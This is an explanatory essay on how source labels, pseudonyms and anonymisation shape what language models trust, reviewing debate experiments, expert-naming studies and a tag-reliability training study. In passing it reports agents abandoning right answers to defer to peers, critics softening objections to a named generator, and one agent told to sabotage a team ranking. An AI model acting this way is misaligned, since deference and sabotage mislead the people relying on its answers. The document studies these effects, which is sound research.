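# How hiding or naming information sources changes what an AI learns to trust

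## What it means to trust a message or its source

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and answers questions by producing more text. Most of what it reads is claims made by others, which it gets from web pages during training and later from search results, users' messages and the answers of other AI models. Some claims come with a source label, which is any text that indicates where the claim comes from, such as a name, a web address, a job title or the words "another AI". The people who build these systems decide which labels the model sees. Their choice matters most when claims conflict, because the model then has to accept one and reject another, and a label is one of the few things it can use to decide.

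Content-based trust means accepting or rejecting a claim because of what it says and the reasons given for it, while reputation-based trust means doing so because of who supposedly made it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010) draws a similar distinction in human communication between deciding what to believe and deciding who to believe. Content alone can settle some claims, such as a logical proof, which is believable even from a liar, or a contradiction, which is unbelievable even from an expert. Most claims require weighing both content and source. In one of the paper's examples, a person guesses that Gil is in his early twenties, but Lucy, whom the person trusts, says he must be in his early thirties. The person has to revise either the guess or their confidence in Lucy, and it is not obvious which.

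Experiments show people making both adjustments. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, had participants read short claims, such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, and then told them that the speaker was a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable speakers raised belief in a claim by about 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and unreliable speakers lowered it by about 0.7. In a companion experiment on how claims affect views of the speaker, an expected claim raised the speaker's rating by about 0.5 points and a surprising one lowered it by about 1.1. When the researchers repeated the work with online workers, three of the four effects held up, but the drop after a surprising claim shrank to 0.2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

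Content-based trust can also form without checking, when a reader accepts an argument because it looks rigorous. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a number. In some versions, one source backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. When the models reviewed that claim on its own, they named the flaw at least 95% of the time. Inside the thread, impossible statistics still had about 74% of the added influence that valid ones had. The experiment used prompts and involved no training, but it suggests that if hiding names makes a model rely more on content, the model may still be relying on how rigorous that content looks.

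When readers cannot judge the content of a message, they rely on its source, as *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) notes in a review of how readers weigh what AI systems tell them. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI models that consult each other. A model that lacks the knowledge to verify a peer's answer may find the peer's past performance easier to assess than its argument.

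### Three policies

A developer who controls the labels has three main options. One is the no-label policy, in which the developer removes every label so that the reader cannot tell the sources apart. The reader then has only the content and perhaps a rough idea of how good the sources are on average.

Under the stable-pseudonym policy, each source keeps one uninformative name, such as "Source 7". The reader can use the name to link a new claim to the source's earlier ones. From this history of answers, called a track record, the reader can estimate the source's reliability, which is the probability that its claim is correct.

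The real-name policy lets the reader use everything it already associates with the name. For a language model, those associations come from what its training text contained about a newspaper, a university or a profession, including prejudices.

A developer can let source labels influence some of a model's decisions and not others. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, study fact-checking models that see a reliability label on each piece of evidence. They propose that the evidence text alone should decide the verdict, while the labels should affect how confident the model is and whether it looks for more evidence. They concede that other rules are defensible, such as giving no verdict when every source is poor.

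### Where a label can enter

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Developers can put source information, such as a web address, before each document, which is called metadata conditioning. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a recipe that puts the web domain before each document for the first 90% of training, then uses the documents alone for the last 10% so that the finished model also works without labels. Replacing each domain with a fixed random code would turn this into a pseudonym policy.

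Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions with answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring rule rewards the better ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. Both stages can include labels. Su and colleagues use reinforcement learning on evidence marked as high or low trust. Zhou and colleagues use it on models that see their peers' answers from earlier rounds, which amounts to a pseudonym policy.

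The prompt is the text a model reads when it answers. It does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Two common methods put other parties' claims in the prompt. In multi-agent debate, several model instances answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The usual debate prompt marks each answer as the model's own or a peer's. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) removes those marks without retraining anything. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents and adds them to the prompt. These documents often disagree, and *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tests how source labels affect a model's answers when they do. It shows 13 models two conflicting tables about a fictional person or place, first without sources and then with them, and measures how much the probability of each answer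 changes.

### How much a report should count

Probability theory gives a standard against which to judge such movements. Take a question with K options, exactly one of them right. A source names the right option with probability r, and when it errs it picks each of the K − 1 wrong options equally often. Suppose it reports option A. If A is right, the chance of that report was r. If any other option is right, the chance was (1 − r)/(K − 1). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, multiplies the reader's odds on A by the ratio of those two chances, the likelihood ratio:

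r(K − 1) / (1 − r)

It is often handier to work with log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), using natural logarithms, and on this scale the multiplication becomes an addition. The report therefore shifts the log-odds of A by

log( r(K − 1) / (1 − r) )

The reader's starting belief does not appear in the formula, so the shift is the same for a doubter and a believer, though they end in different places. On a four-option question, a report from a source with r = 0.9 takes a reader who gave A a 25% chance to 90%, and a reader who gave it 10% to 75%. For K = 4 the rule gives these values:

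| Reliability r | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.575 | 4.06 | 1.40 |
| 0.60 | 4.5 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 27 | 3.30 |

A source that is right 25% of the time on four options does no better than guessing, so its report should not change anyone's belief. If it is right less often than that, its report is evidence against the option it names. Participants in the valium study responded this way, lowering their belief in a claim when an unreliable speaker made it. With ten options, the same 25% accuracy is much better than chance, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 3.

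*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses the four-option version as a benchmark for models that are told how accurate a source is. The models tested depart widely from this benchmark.

### A worked example

Suppose a reader answers four-option questions and is right 60% of the time on its own. For each question, it gets one report from a source picked at random. Half of the sources are right 90% of the time and half are right 25% of the time. When the reader or a source is wrong, it is equally likely to choose any of the three wrong options, and the source's errors are independent of the reader's.

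Without labels, the reader must treat each report as coming from an average source, with reliability (0.9 + 0.25)/2 = 0.575 and a likelihood ratio of 4.06, compared with 4.5 for the reader's own answer. If the reader favours A and the report names B, the rule gives A a probability of about 43% and B about 38%, with the other two options sharing the rest. The reader therefore does best by always keeping its own answer. It scores 60%, the same as it would without the reports, even though half of them come from sources with reliability 0.9.

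When labels reveal whether a source is good or poor, the reader can respond to the same disagreement differently. A report from a good source has a ratio of 27, which raises B to about 81%, while a report from a poor source has a ratio of 1, which leaves A at 60%. The reader therefore follows good sources, keeps its own answer when the source is poor, and scores (90% + 60%)/2 = 75%.

A pseudonym falls between naming a source and hiding it, depending on how many past answers the reader has seen under it. Suppose the reader has seen one and knows whether it was right. If it was right, the source's expected reliability rises to about 76%, which is high enough to follow. If it was wrong, expected reliability falls to about 33%. A reader who acts on that single past answer scores about 69%, and longer records bring the score closer to 75%.

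The gain depends on how accurate the reader is alone. The labels add only 5 points for a reader who is right 80% of the time, and none for one who is right 90% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the reader knows each source's reliability, which real models may not. A real label gives a job title, such as "clinical nurse specialist", or a web domain, but not a figure such as 90%. In a prompt experiment using real news outlets, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*) found that 13 models did little better than chance at updating more in response to the more reliable outlet. Reliability also varies by topic and motive. Sperber et al. imagine an informant who is trustworthy on Japanese prints, except when she is selling one.

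A report should shift the reader's belief less when the reader has to estimate the source's reliability from its record. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) derives the rule for this case for two-option questions. A single new report produces a shift of log(α/β), where α is the number of past right answers plus a starting value and β is the same for wrong answers. With starting values of 1, a source with nine right answers and one wrong gets a shift of log(10/2), or 1.6, while a source known to be right 90% of the time would get log 9, or 2.2. The first shift is smaller because ten answers are weak evidence of 90% reliability.

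The example also assumes that the reader cannot check the content, and its result depends mostly on this assumption. Suppose the reader could instead recognise a right answer on seeing it, as with a proof that is hard to find but easy to verify. That reader would be right alone 60% of the time and would get the right answer from the report in 57.5% of the remaining cases, for a total of 83% with or without labels. Labels help when the reader cannot check the content, so a policy that suits arithmetic may not suit medical statistics.

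Each question here has only one report. If two unlabelled sources agreed, their combined ratio would be about 16, enough to overturn the reader's answer, but only if neither report depended on the other. Classic models such as the one in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* explicitly require this independence, and a copied or repeated report violates it.

### Changing the prompt and changing the training

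Most experiments on source labels change the prompt. A researcher takes a trained model, asks the same question with "a professor" and then with "my dog" as the source, and compares the answers. Because only the label changes, it must account for any difference in the answers. But the comparison shows only what the model had learned about such labels before the experiment began. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own experiments, which measure sensitivity to how a prompt frames a source and leave open whether a model can learn who is reliable.

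To find out what a model learns from source labels, researchers have to train models that differ only in those labels and give them the same test. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) takes this approach, comparing models pretrained with source information before each document to models pretrained without it.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on statements that had random six-character strings as source labels. One string preceded statements that agreed with the rest of the training data, and another preceded statements that contradicted it. They then trained the model on new statements carrying the two strings, and it absorbed more from those with the reliable string. The effect was small but statistically significant. Since the strings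 meant nothing beforehand, the difference had to come from the fine-tuning. A test that used "Wikipedia" as the label could not have shown this, because the model would already have seen the name thousands of times.

The two kinds of experiment work best together, with training as the treatment and a prompt change to measure its effect. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "(Reward: 5)" always appeared beside the correct option. The note works like a source that has never been wrong, although it is not a source label. When they moved it to a wrong option in the prompt, the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions, compared with 12–16% for models fine-tuned on the same task without the note. The models trained with the note still answered 72–78% of questions correctly when it was absent, so a test without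 it would have missed their dependence on it.

Training can also make a model rely more on source labels when nobody intends it. Su and colleagues swapped the high and low trust labels on evidence while leaving the text alone. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the swap changed 10.5% of confident verdicts before reinforcement learning and 15.0% after, although the labels were not part of the reward. A plausible reason is that every claim in the training data with a low-trust source happened to be false. In a model half the size, the same training had only small and mixed effects.

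Training experiments are scarce partly because they cost more and partly because outsiders rarely have the materials. Guo and colleagues wanted to know how reward training shapes a model's response to other people's suggestions, but they lacked the training details and intermediate versions of the released models they studied. So they trained a small model on artificial questions, rewarding it equally for following an informative source and a worthless one. It learned to follow both but gave more weight to the informative source.

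## The case for hiding sources, and its test in debates between AI agents

The argument for the no-label policy has two premises. First, an author's name adds no evidence once a reader can fully assess the argument. Second, readers who see a name defer to it anyway, accepting bad arguments from impressive sources and dismissing good ones from unimpressive sources. If both are true, a label can only mislead, and a developer should remove it.

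The premise about evidence follows from how a name comes to count as evidence in the first place. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them. People who know the subject come across those arguments and then assert the claims, so an expert's assertion is a sign that a good argument exists somewhere. A reader who has the argument in hand no longer needs the sign. In the language of probability theory, the argument screens off the author:

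P(claim | argument, author) = P(claim | argument)

A reader who knows only that an expert believes a claim can still learn a lot from the argument for it.

If a message claims that 8,051 is not a prime number because it equals 83 × 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm this in a minute, whoever wrote it. But if a message reports that the water in a village well contains 12 micrograms of arsenic per litre, the reader cannot tell whether the measurement is real or invented, even if the writer adds the date, the instrument and the method. The evidence is one person's word that they took a sample and read the instrument correctly, so that person's honesty and skill are part of the evidence.

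Many arguments fall between these cases, because readers check imperfectly. Suppose that 90% of one author's proofs are valid and 50% of another's, and that a reader never rejects a valid proof but catches a flawed one 80% of the time. A proof that passes the reader's check is valid with probability 98% if the better author wrote it and 83% if the worse one did. Checking cuts the difference between the authors from 40 points to about 14, and a reader who caught 99% of flawed proofs would cut it to about 1. Knowing the author can also help the reader judge what an argument leaves out, since a specialist is more likely to have known of any contrary evidence and dropped the claim.

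The case for hiding names is strongest when the reader checks well and defers too much. Language models do not always check well. In Pradhan and Goley's workplace threads, they could name a statistical flaw in a claim when they reviewed it alone, yet still be swayed by the claim in a discussion. The evidence that they defer too much is stronger. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measures how often a model that answers correctly on its own switches to a wrong answer given by a majority of its peers. When the prompt gave the majority credentials, this rate stayed high whatever standing the prompt gave the model. When the majority had no credentials, the rate depended on whether the model shared the majority's standing.

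### An anonymised debate

Choi and colleagues tested the no-label policy by removing the labels that tell a debating agent which answer is its own and which is a peer's. In their main experiment, five copies of one model debate, and each sees only its own answer and that of one assigned peer. The copies give different answers because the software picks each word partly at random. A majority vote decides the final answer.

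The standard prompt repeats the question and gives the agent's earlier answer under the words "This was your most recent opinion". The peer's answer follows, under a line introducing the opinions of other agents. The anonymised prompt lists the same two answers as "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" in random order, so neither number consistently refers to the same agent. Style gives the agent little help in recognising its own answer, because the peer in this experiment is a copy of the same model and writes in much the same way.

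The standard and anonymised prompts differ in more than their labels. In the standard prompt, the agent's own answer always comes first. Both prompts end by asking the agent to consider "these agents' opinions" and update its response. In the anonymised prompt, that request covers both answers. In the standard prompt, it comes right after the other agents' opinions, so a model could reasonably read it as a request to weigh only those. Some of the deference in the standard debate may therefore come from following the prompt's instruction.

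### Separating belief from identity

The analysis uses only cases in which an agent and its peer disagreed in the previous round. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to the peer's earlier answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it repeats its own. The two may not add up to 1, because an agent can move to a third answer. For Llama-8B on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, conformity was 0.437 and obstinacy 0.313, which leaves a quarter of the cases in neither group.

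High conformity does not prove deference. An agent may switch because the peer's answer already seemed plausible to it, or because it was unsure and would have changed its mind anyway. The second reason can be common: in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o reconsidered questions on which they had disagreed, and kept only 3,277 of 5,200 answers even without seeing a peer's answer. Comparing a labelled debate with an anonymised one helps isolate deference, since agents reconsider their answers in both.

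To separate belief from deference, Choi and colleagues model an agent as holding a positive number for each possible answer, which works like a count of the evidence for that answer. To respond, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these numbers as its parameters, then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over many draws, the chance of each answer is its number divided by the sum of all the numbers.

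When the agent reads the two answers, it adds a weight w(self) to the number for its own previous answer and a weight w(peer) to the number for the peer's. Write b(own) and b(peer) for the numbers before the update and T for the total afterwards. Then:

conformity = (b(peer) + w(peer)) / T

obstinacy = (b(own) + w(self)) / T

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between them:

gap = (b(peer) − b(own)) / T + (w(peer) − w(self)) / T

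The first fraction is the belief difference, which reflects what the agent thought of the two answers before the exchange, and the second is the identity bias, which reflects only whose answers they were. The second fraction should be zero in an anonymised debate, because an agent that cannot tell its own answer from its peer's has no basis for weighting them differently. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the gap with labels minus the gap without them. In the model it equals (w(peer) − w(self)) / T, and a positive value means the labels push the agent towards its peer.

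Suppose an agent is choosing between two answers, with a belief of 3 in its own and 2 in its peer's. With labels, it gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 3, so the total rises from 5 to 9. Conformity is (2 + 3)/9, or 0.56, and obstinacy is (3 + 1)/9, or 0.44, for a gap of +0.11. Without labels, it gives each answer a weight of 2. Conformity becomes 0.44 and obstinacy 0.56, for a gap of −0.11. The coefficient is 0.22. The agent initially favors its own answer in both cases, but with labels it becomes more likely to give the peer's.

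Under the model, the average gap without labels should be zero when all agents are copies, because an agent's own answer and its peer's come from the same distribution and belief differences should cancel out over many questions. To check the model, Choi and colleagues fitted it to some of their data. For Qwen-7B on medical questions, the fitted gap with labels was 0.452 and the observed gap was 0.435. The match was looser on GPQA, with a fitted gap of 0.483 and an observed gap of 0.392.

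### What removing the labels changed

The experiment covered five models and four benchmarks: GPQA, professional medicine questions, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage), and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The coefficients for the first round of debate were as follows.

| Model | GPQA | Medicine | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
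| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The labels pushed agents towards their peers in 18 of the 20 cases, and both exceptions came from Mistral-7B. The largest effect was for Qwen-32B on the medical questions, where agents who disagreed with a peer switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and 51% without. Removing the labels reduced the gap between conformity and obstinacy in that case from 0.608 to 0.024. The bias coefficients were also higher in the second round of debate than in the first.

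A positive coefficient can occur even when anonymisation leaves an agent about as far from even-handed as before. On the medical questions, Llama-8B's gap went from +0.151 with labels to −0.157 without them, so it switched from favouring its peer's answers to favouring its own by about the same amount. The theoretical model predicts a gap of zero without labels and does not explain why Llama-8B's differed.

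Choi and colleagues also counted switches that changed whether an answer was right. In the same medical debates, Qwen-32B agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64.3% less often without labels than with them. They abandoned a wrong answer after seeing a peer's right one only 14.9% less often. Harmful switches also fell by more than helpful ones in most other combinations of model and benchmark.

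This is better evidence of judgement than the near-zero gaps. An agent that tossed a coin between the two answers would also have a gap of zero, but it would drop right answers as often as wrong ones. In an example from the printed transcripts, an agent had correctly attributed a baby's persistent diarrhoea to a temporary inability to digest lactose. Its peer's reasoning supported the same diagnosis, but the peer chose fructose intolerance in its last line. In the labelled debate, the agent reached the right answer again, then mentioned its peer's opinion and switched to the wrong one. In the anonymised debate, it compared the two explanations and kept the right answer.

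### Why accuracy hardly changed

Despite these shifts, the debates stayed about as accurate. Switching rates affect accuracy only when one agent is right and the other is wrong. Even then, a vote among five agents often has the same result when one of them changes its answer. If two copies disagree and each defers completely to the other, they swap answers, and the group has as many right answers as before.

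Choi and colleagues also prove that, within their model, hiding the labels should not be expected to improve accuracy. Suppose every agent gives the right answer with probability 60%. However an agent weights its own answer and its peer's, on average 60% of the total weight goes to the right answer, so its expected chance of being right remains 60%. Weights of 1 and 3 give the same expected accuracy as weights of 2 and 2, which means the labels do not reduce expected accuracy in such a debate.

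The proof leaves out most of what the no-label policy is supposed to achieve. In the model, each answer adds a fixed weight however good or bad its argument, so an agent with equal weights counts both answers equally without judging either. Real agents can do the same. Choi and colleagues examined five GPQA questions on which a Llama-8B agent kept a right answer in the labelled debate but lost it in the anonymised one. In four of them, the anonymised agent gave all the responses the same weight and reached a wrong conclusion. Choi and colleagues chose these cases because the agent had gone wrong, so the cases show that this failure can happen, but not how often.

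The proof also requires all agents to draw their answers from the same distribution, which rules out differences in ability. Extending the model to unequal agents shows what those differences do. Suppose there are two possible answers, one agent is right 80% of the time and the other 40%, and each starts with a total belief of 5 and adds a total weight of 4 after reading both answers. Their expected chances of being right are then:

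| Weights | Strong agent | Weak agent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 for each answer | 71% | 49% | 60% |
| 3 for the strong agent's answer, 1 for the weak agent's | 76% | 53% | 64% |
| 1 for the strong agent's answer, 3 for the weak agent's | 67% | 44% | 56% |

When a strong and a weak agent give equal weight to each other's answers, the strong one gets worse by as much as the weak one improves. Labels raise their average performance if they lead both agents to favour the strong agent's answer, and lower it if they lead both to favour the weak agent's. Anonymisation prevents both effects, so whether it helps depends on how well the agents' trust in the labels matches real ability.

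The experiment came closest to testing this when Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen-7B different personas, including a doctor and a general assistant, and had them debate medical questions. Anonymisation cut conformity to the doctor from 52% to 35% and conformity to the assistant from 64% to 43%, about a third in each case. But the doctor was no more accurate than the assistant (both were right about 80% of the time when they answered alone), so hiding which was which could not have done any harm. It is also unclear whether agents knew when they were reading the doctor's answer, since the published debate prompt identifies a peer only as another agent.

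All these results come from changing the prompt, so they do not show whether hiding labels in training would teach a model to judge arguments better. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

### A conflicting result on the same label

In a later experiment, *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that the same label has the opposite effect. They ran debates among three copies of a model, then swapped the text in two slots of the prompt, one for the agent's own previous opinion and one for a disagreeing peer's, without changing the wording of either response. They measured how the swap changed the relative probability of the two answers when the agent had to choose.

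All three models gave a response more weight when the prompt labeled it as their own. The label multiplied the odds of that response's answer over the rival answer by about 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B. Changing a response's position in the prompt changed the odds by about 3% at most, which suggests the fixed order in Choi and colleagues' standard prompt explains little of their result.

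Llama-3.1-8B took part in both experiments and leaned towards its peers in one and towards itself in the other. This may be because Batra and colleagues measured the agent's preference straight after it read the responses, while Choi and colleagues recorded its answer after it had written out its reasoning. The two can differ a good deal. Among Llama agents that went on to change their answers in a debate, Batra and colleagues found that only 52% already favoured the new answer before writing anything. An agent could therefore favour its own answer at first and switch to the peer's while writing out its reasoning. Taking both measurements in the same debates would test this.

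For now, a developer who removes the labels can expect to remove a bias but cannot be sure of its direction. Without labels, agents still see how many peers gave each answer, as well as the content of the answers. In Choi and colleagues' model, four equally weighted peers who disagree with an agent together carry four times the weight of one.

Batra and colleagues' agents also responded to more than labels. For Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning alone had more than twice the effect of its final answer alone. When the researchers described a peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions, the record mattered more than the title in all three models. A professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Full anonymisation would remove the record along with the title, even though the record is more informative.

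### Strong and weak agents together

Hiding names could do the most damage in groups of agents with unequal ability. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that adding weaker models to a debate can lower its accuracy, and that agents often give up right answers as the discussion goes on. If the agents knew which of them were weak, they could give those agents' answers less weight.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested whether agents use knowledge of who the expert is. Each team had four models of different strength, such as GPT-5 with GPT-4o and two others, and was given 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The researchers either named the agent with the most expertise on each question in the prompt or didn't tell the team who the expert was. They tried both a standard debate and an open discussion, each ending in a majority vote.

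| Benchmark | Debate, expert unnamed | Debate, expert named | Discussion, expert unnamed | Discussion, expert named | Always following the named expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 87% | 86% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 80% | 83% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 48% | 53% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 26% | 23% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 70% | 75% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

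In the debates, naming the expert raised accuracy on three benchmarks and lowered it on two, for an average gain of about 2 points. With 100 questions per benchmark, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. In the open discussions, the average gain was about 7 points, and no benchmark got worse. So knowing which agent is the expert can help, and hiding it gives up a benefit that Choi and colleagues' experiment could not detect.

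These gains are probably higher than a real label would produce. For each question, the researchers gave the expert label to an agent that had answered correctly, whenever there was one. No job title or model name could identify a correct agent that reliably. The researchers also used software to search for the label wording that gave the highest accuracy, and on three of the five benchmarks the selected wording was an instruction to defer to the expert almost completely.

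Even so, the teams did not make full use of the label. Submitting the named expert's answer would have scored about 74% on average, compared with 68% for the discussions and 64% for the debates. Pappu and colleagues saw the same failure when teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon and one agent had been given the official reasoning. The average ranking error was about 25 whether or not the team knew who the expert was, and about 15 for the expert alone. In the transcripts, agents proposed compromises between the expert's ranking and everyone else's, and the teams that compromised more did worse. But compromising also protected the teams, which lost little accuracy when the researchers told one agent to sabotage the ranking.

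Names can also do harm by dividing agents into factions, even when no agent defers to an expert. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families such as Qwen and Gemma, to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. When agents could see each other's model family, they split along family lines, although nothing in the task rewarded this. When the researchers shuffled the family names, the agents grouped by the false names. Factions also formed when colours replaced the names, so the reputation of the real names cannot be the whole cause.

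The factions made groups less accurate as well as slower. When agents discussed a GPQA question and then elected a leader to answer it, showing the true family names multiplied the rate of correct answers by 0.91 in groups of nine and 0.89 in groups of twelve. Agents in the comparison groups could still tell one another apart, however, because they had to address messages and vote for one another. The experiment is therefore evidence against labels that several agents share, but it doesn't show whether giving each agent a separate name does any harm.

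Other tests of hiding names have been too small to support firm conclusions. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, adapted the Identity Bias Coefficient to a system in which three agents score political statements, read each other's scores and reasons, and revise. When model names were shown, agents moved slightly more towards their peers if all three were copies of the same model (Claude, Gemini or GPT), and slightly less if the panel contained one of each. Dietrich interprets this reversal as evidence that mixed panels resist identity bias better, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Agents moved substantially towards their peers with or without the names.

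*When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) removed role labels from debates in which one copy of Claude 4 Sonnet cleaned a data table and another criticised its work. The share of correct cells was 89.8% without the labels and 91.5% with them, a difference well within chance for 50 tasks. But critics who knew they were addressing "the Generator" softened their objections, while anonymised critics rejected faulty steps outright.

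A developer can keep a label without showing it to every agent. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest leaving model identities out of the agents' prompts and keeping them in the program that coordinates the agents, which can use them to assign work and trace errors. Pappu and colleagues' results give another reason to consider this. Their teams lost much of the benefit of a nearly perfect label by discussing it, whereas a coordinating program with the same information could have submitted the expert's answer. The program would still need a way to identify the expert, which hiding the agents' names from one another does not provide.

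## The case for naming sources, and what models learn from labelled documents

The argument for naming sources begins with claims that no reader can check from the text alone, such as the arsenic reading from the village well. Much of a language model's training data consists of such claims, including dates, places, measurements and accounts of what somebody said at a meeting. If a developer hides the sources' names, the model has little basis for choosing between conflicting versions except how often it has seen each one and how confident each sounds.

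People face the same problem, and philosophers have argued for centuries about what entitles them to believe what others say. David Hume held that people trust testimony because they have found that reports of a given kind usually match the facts. Thomas Reid thought that people believe others by default, as children must, and learn to hold back after someone deceives them. On both accounts, listeners must be able to tell speakers apart, whether to know what kind of witness is talking (Hume) or to recognise someone who has lied to them before (Reid). Sperber et al. add that a good informant must be both competent and well disposed towards the listener. The message alone doesn't reliably show either quality, because a careless or dishonest writer can produce the same sentence as a careful one.

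### What a learner loses without names

Training text often contains several reports on the same point, and a learner that has to treat every source as having average reliability ends up counting how many sources support each answer. Suppose a painter is equally likely, before any reports are read, to have been born in any of ten decades. One site, which is right 90% of the time, gives the 1840s. Two others, each right 30% of the time, give the 1850s. Suppose also that errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong decades, and that each kind of site produces half of all reports.

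The likelihood ratio is 81 for the good site and 3.9 for each poor one, or 14.9 for the two poor ones together. A reader who knows which site is which and reasons correctly therefore gives the 1840s a probability of 78%. A reader who reasons just as correctly without the names has to treat every report as 60% reliable, with a ratio of 13.5. The ratios for the two matching reports multiply to 182, so this reader gives the 1850s a probability of 89%.

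The example assumes that the name is the only clue to the source, but a large model may recognise a site by its style, so removing the name may hide less than the developer intended. The example also assumes a reader who wants the truth, whereas pretraining rewards a model for predicting each document, right or wrong. Labels might therefore teach a model only to imitate each site, writing "1840s" after one web address and "1850s" after another. When a user asks for the decade without giving an address, that model could still give the majority answer. For names to be useful in training, the model must also give reliable sources extra weight when it answers without a label.

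### An experiment with two invented sources

Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed their random-tag experiment to look for this extra step. They call it implicit meta-learning because the model learns how much to learn from each new text without being explicitly trained to.

They started with six facts about each of 4,000 famous people, including gender, period of birth, occupation and nationality. They gave most of the people an alias, a random five-character string, which stopped the model from using what it already knew about the name. Each definition linked an alias to a person by listing a tag, the alias and the person's name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" would mean that the source tagged "qwerty" identifies xyz as Cleopatra.

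In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and, in separate examples, on questions and answers about the aliases. For 1,000 people, the definition had the reliable tag and was true, so the answers about xyz, for example, fitted Cleopatra. For another 1,000, the definition had the unreliable tag and named the wrong person. It might identify an alias as Socrates when the answers placed that alias in the United Kingdom. No example mentioned reliability, so the model could learn which tag to trust only by connecting the definitions with the answers.

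In the second stage, the model trained on definitions of 800 new aliases, half with each tag, and saw no questions about them. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases in prompts without tags. They counted an answer as right if it fitted the person in the definition, whichever tag the definition had, so a model that ignored the tags would have done equally well on both halves.

In the main test, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters did better on the aliases that had come with the reliable tag, on average over 20 runs with new tags and aliases each time. The gap was considerably larger when the researchers asked directly for an alias's name. Judging by its training error, the model had learned to reproduce the definitions under both tags equally well, but it used the reliably tagged ones more when answering questions.

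The unreliable tag made the model absorb definitions less, but did not stop it entirely. In the first stage, the model scored slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition. It had evidently absorbed some of the false definitions, even though the training answers contradicted them.

The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted truth. When each tag came with true definitions half the time, the model ignored the tags and absorbed the definitions that fitted the answers. As the tags became more predictive, the model increasingly favoured definitions with the reliable tag. When the tags correctly predicted truth for 95% of people, it absorbed *false* definitions with the reliable tag more than *true* definitions with the unreliable one. It did this even though it had trained on five answered questions about each of these people, which should often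 have been enough to expose a false definition. The reliable tag's track record in training was enough to make the model trust it over this evidence.

A source earned that record by agreeing with the rest of the training data, which may itself be wrong. A model could therefore also learn to trust a site that repeats a common misconception. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give widely supported conspiracy theories as an example of this danger.

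The effect also depended on model size and word order. It appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models, but only in the largest on a harder set of questions about books and films. Size probably matters because the model has to detect contradictions, and a small model may have learned too little about Socrates to recognize that he cannot have lived in the United Kingdom. On questions asking for an alias's name, the effect appeared only when the definition ended with the person's name. Ordinary web pages state facts in every order, so the effect could be less consistent there. The effect doesn't seem to require any prior knowledge of what a trustworthy source looks like, since a small model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed a weak version and an image classifier showed a stronger one.

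### Why a tag changes what a model absorbs

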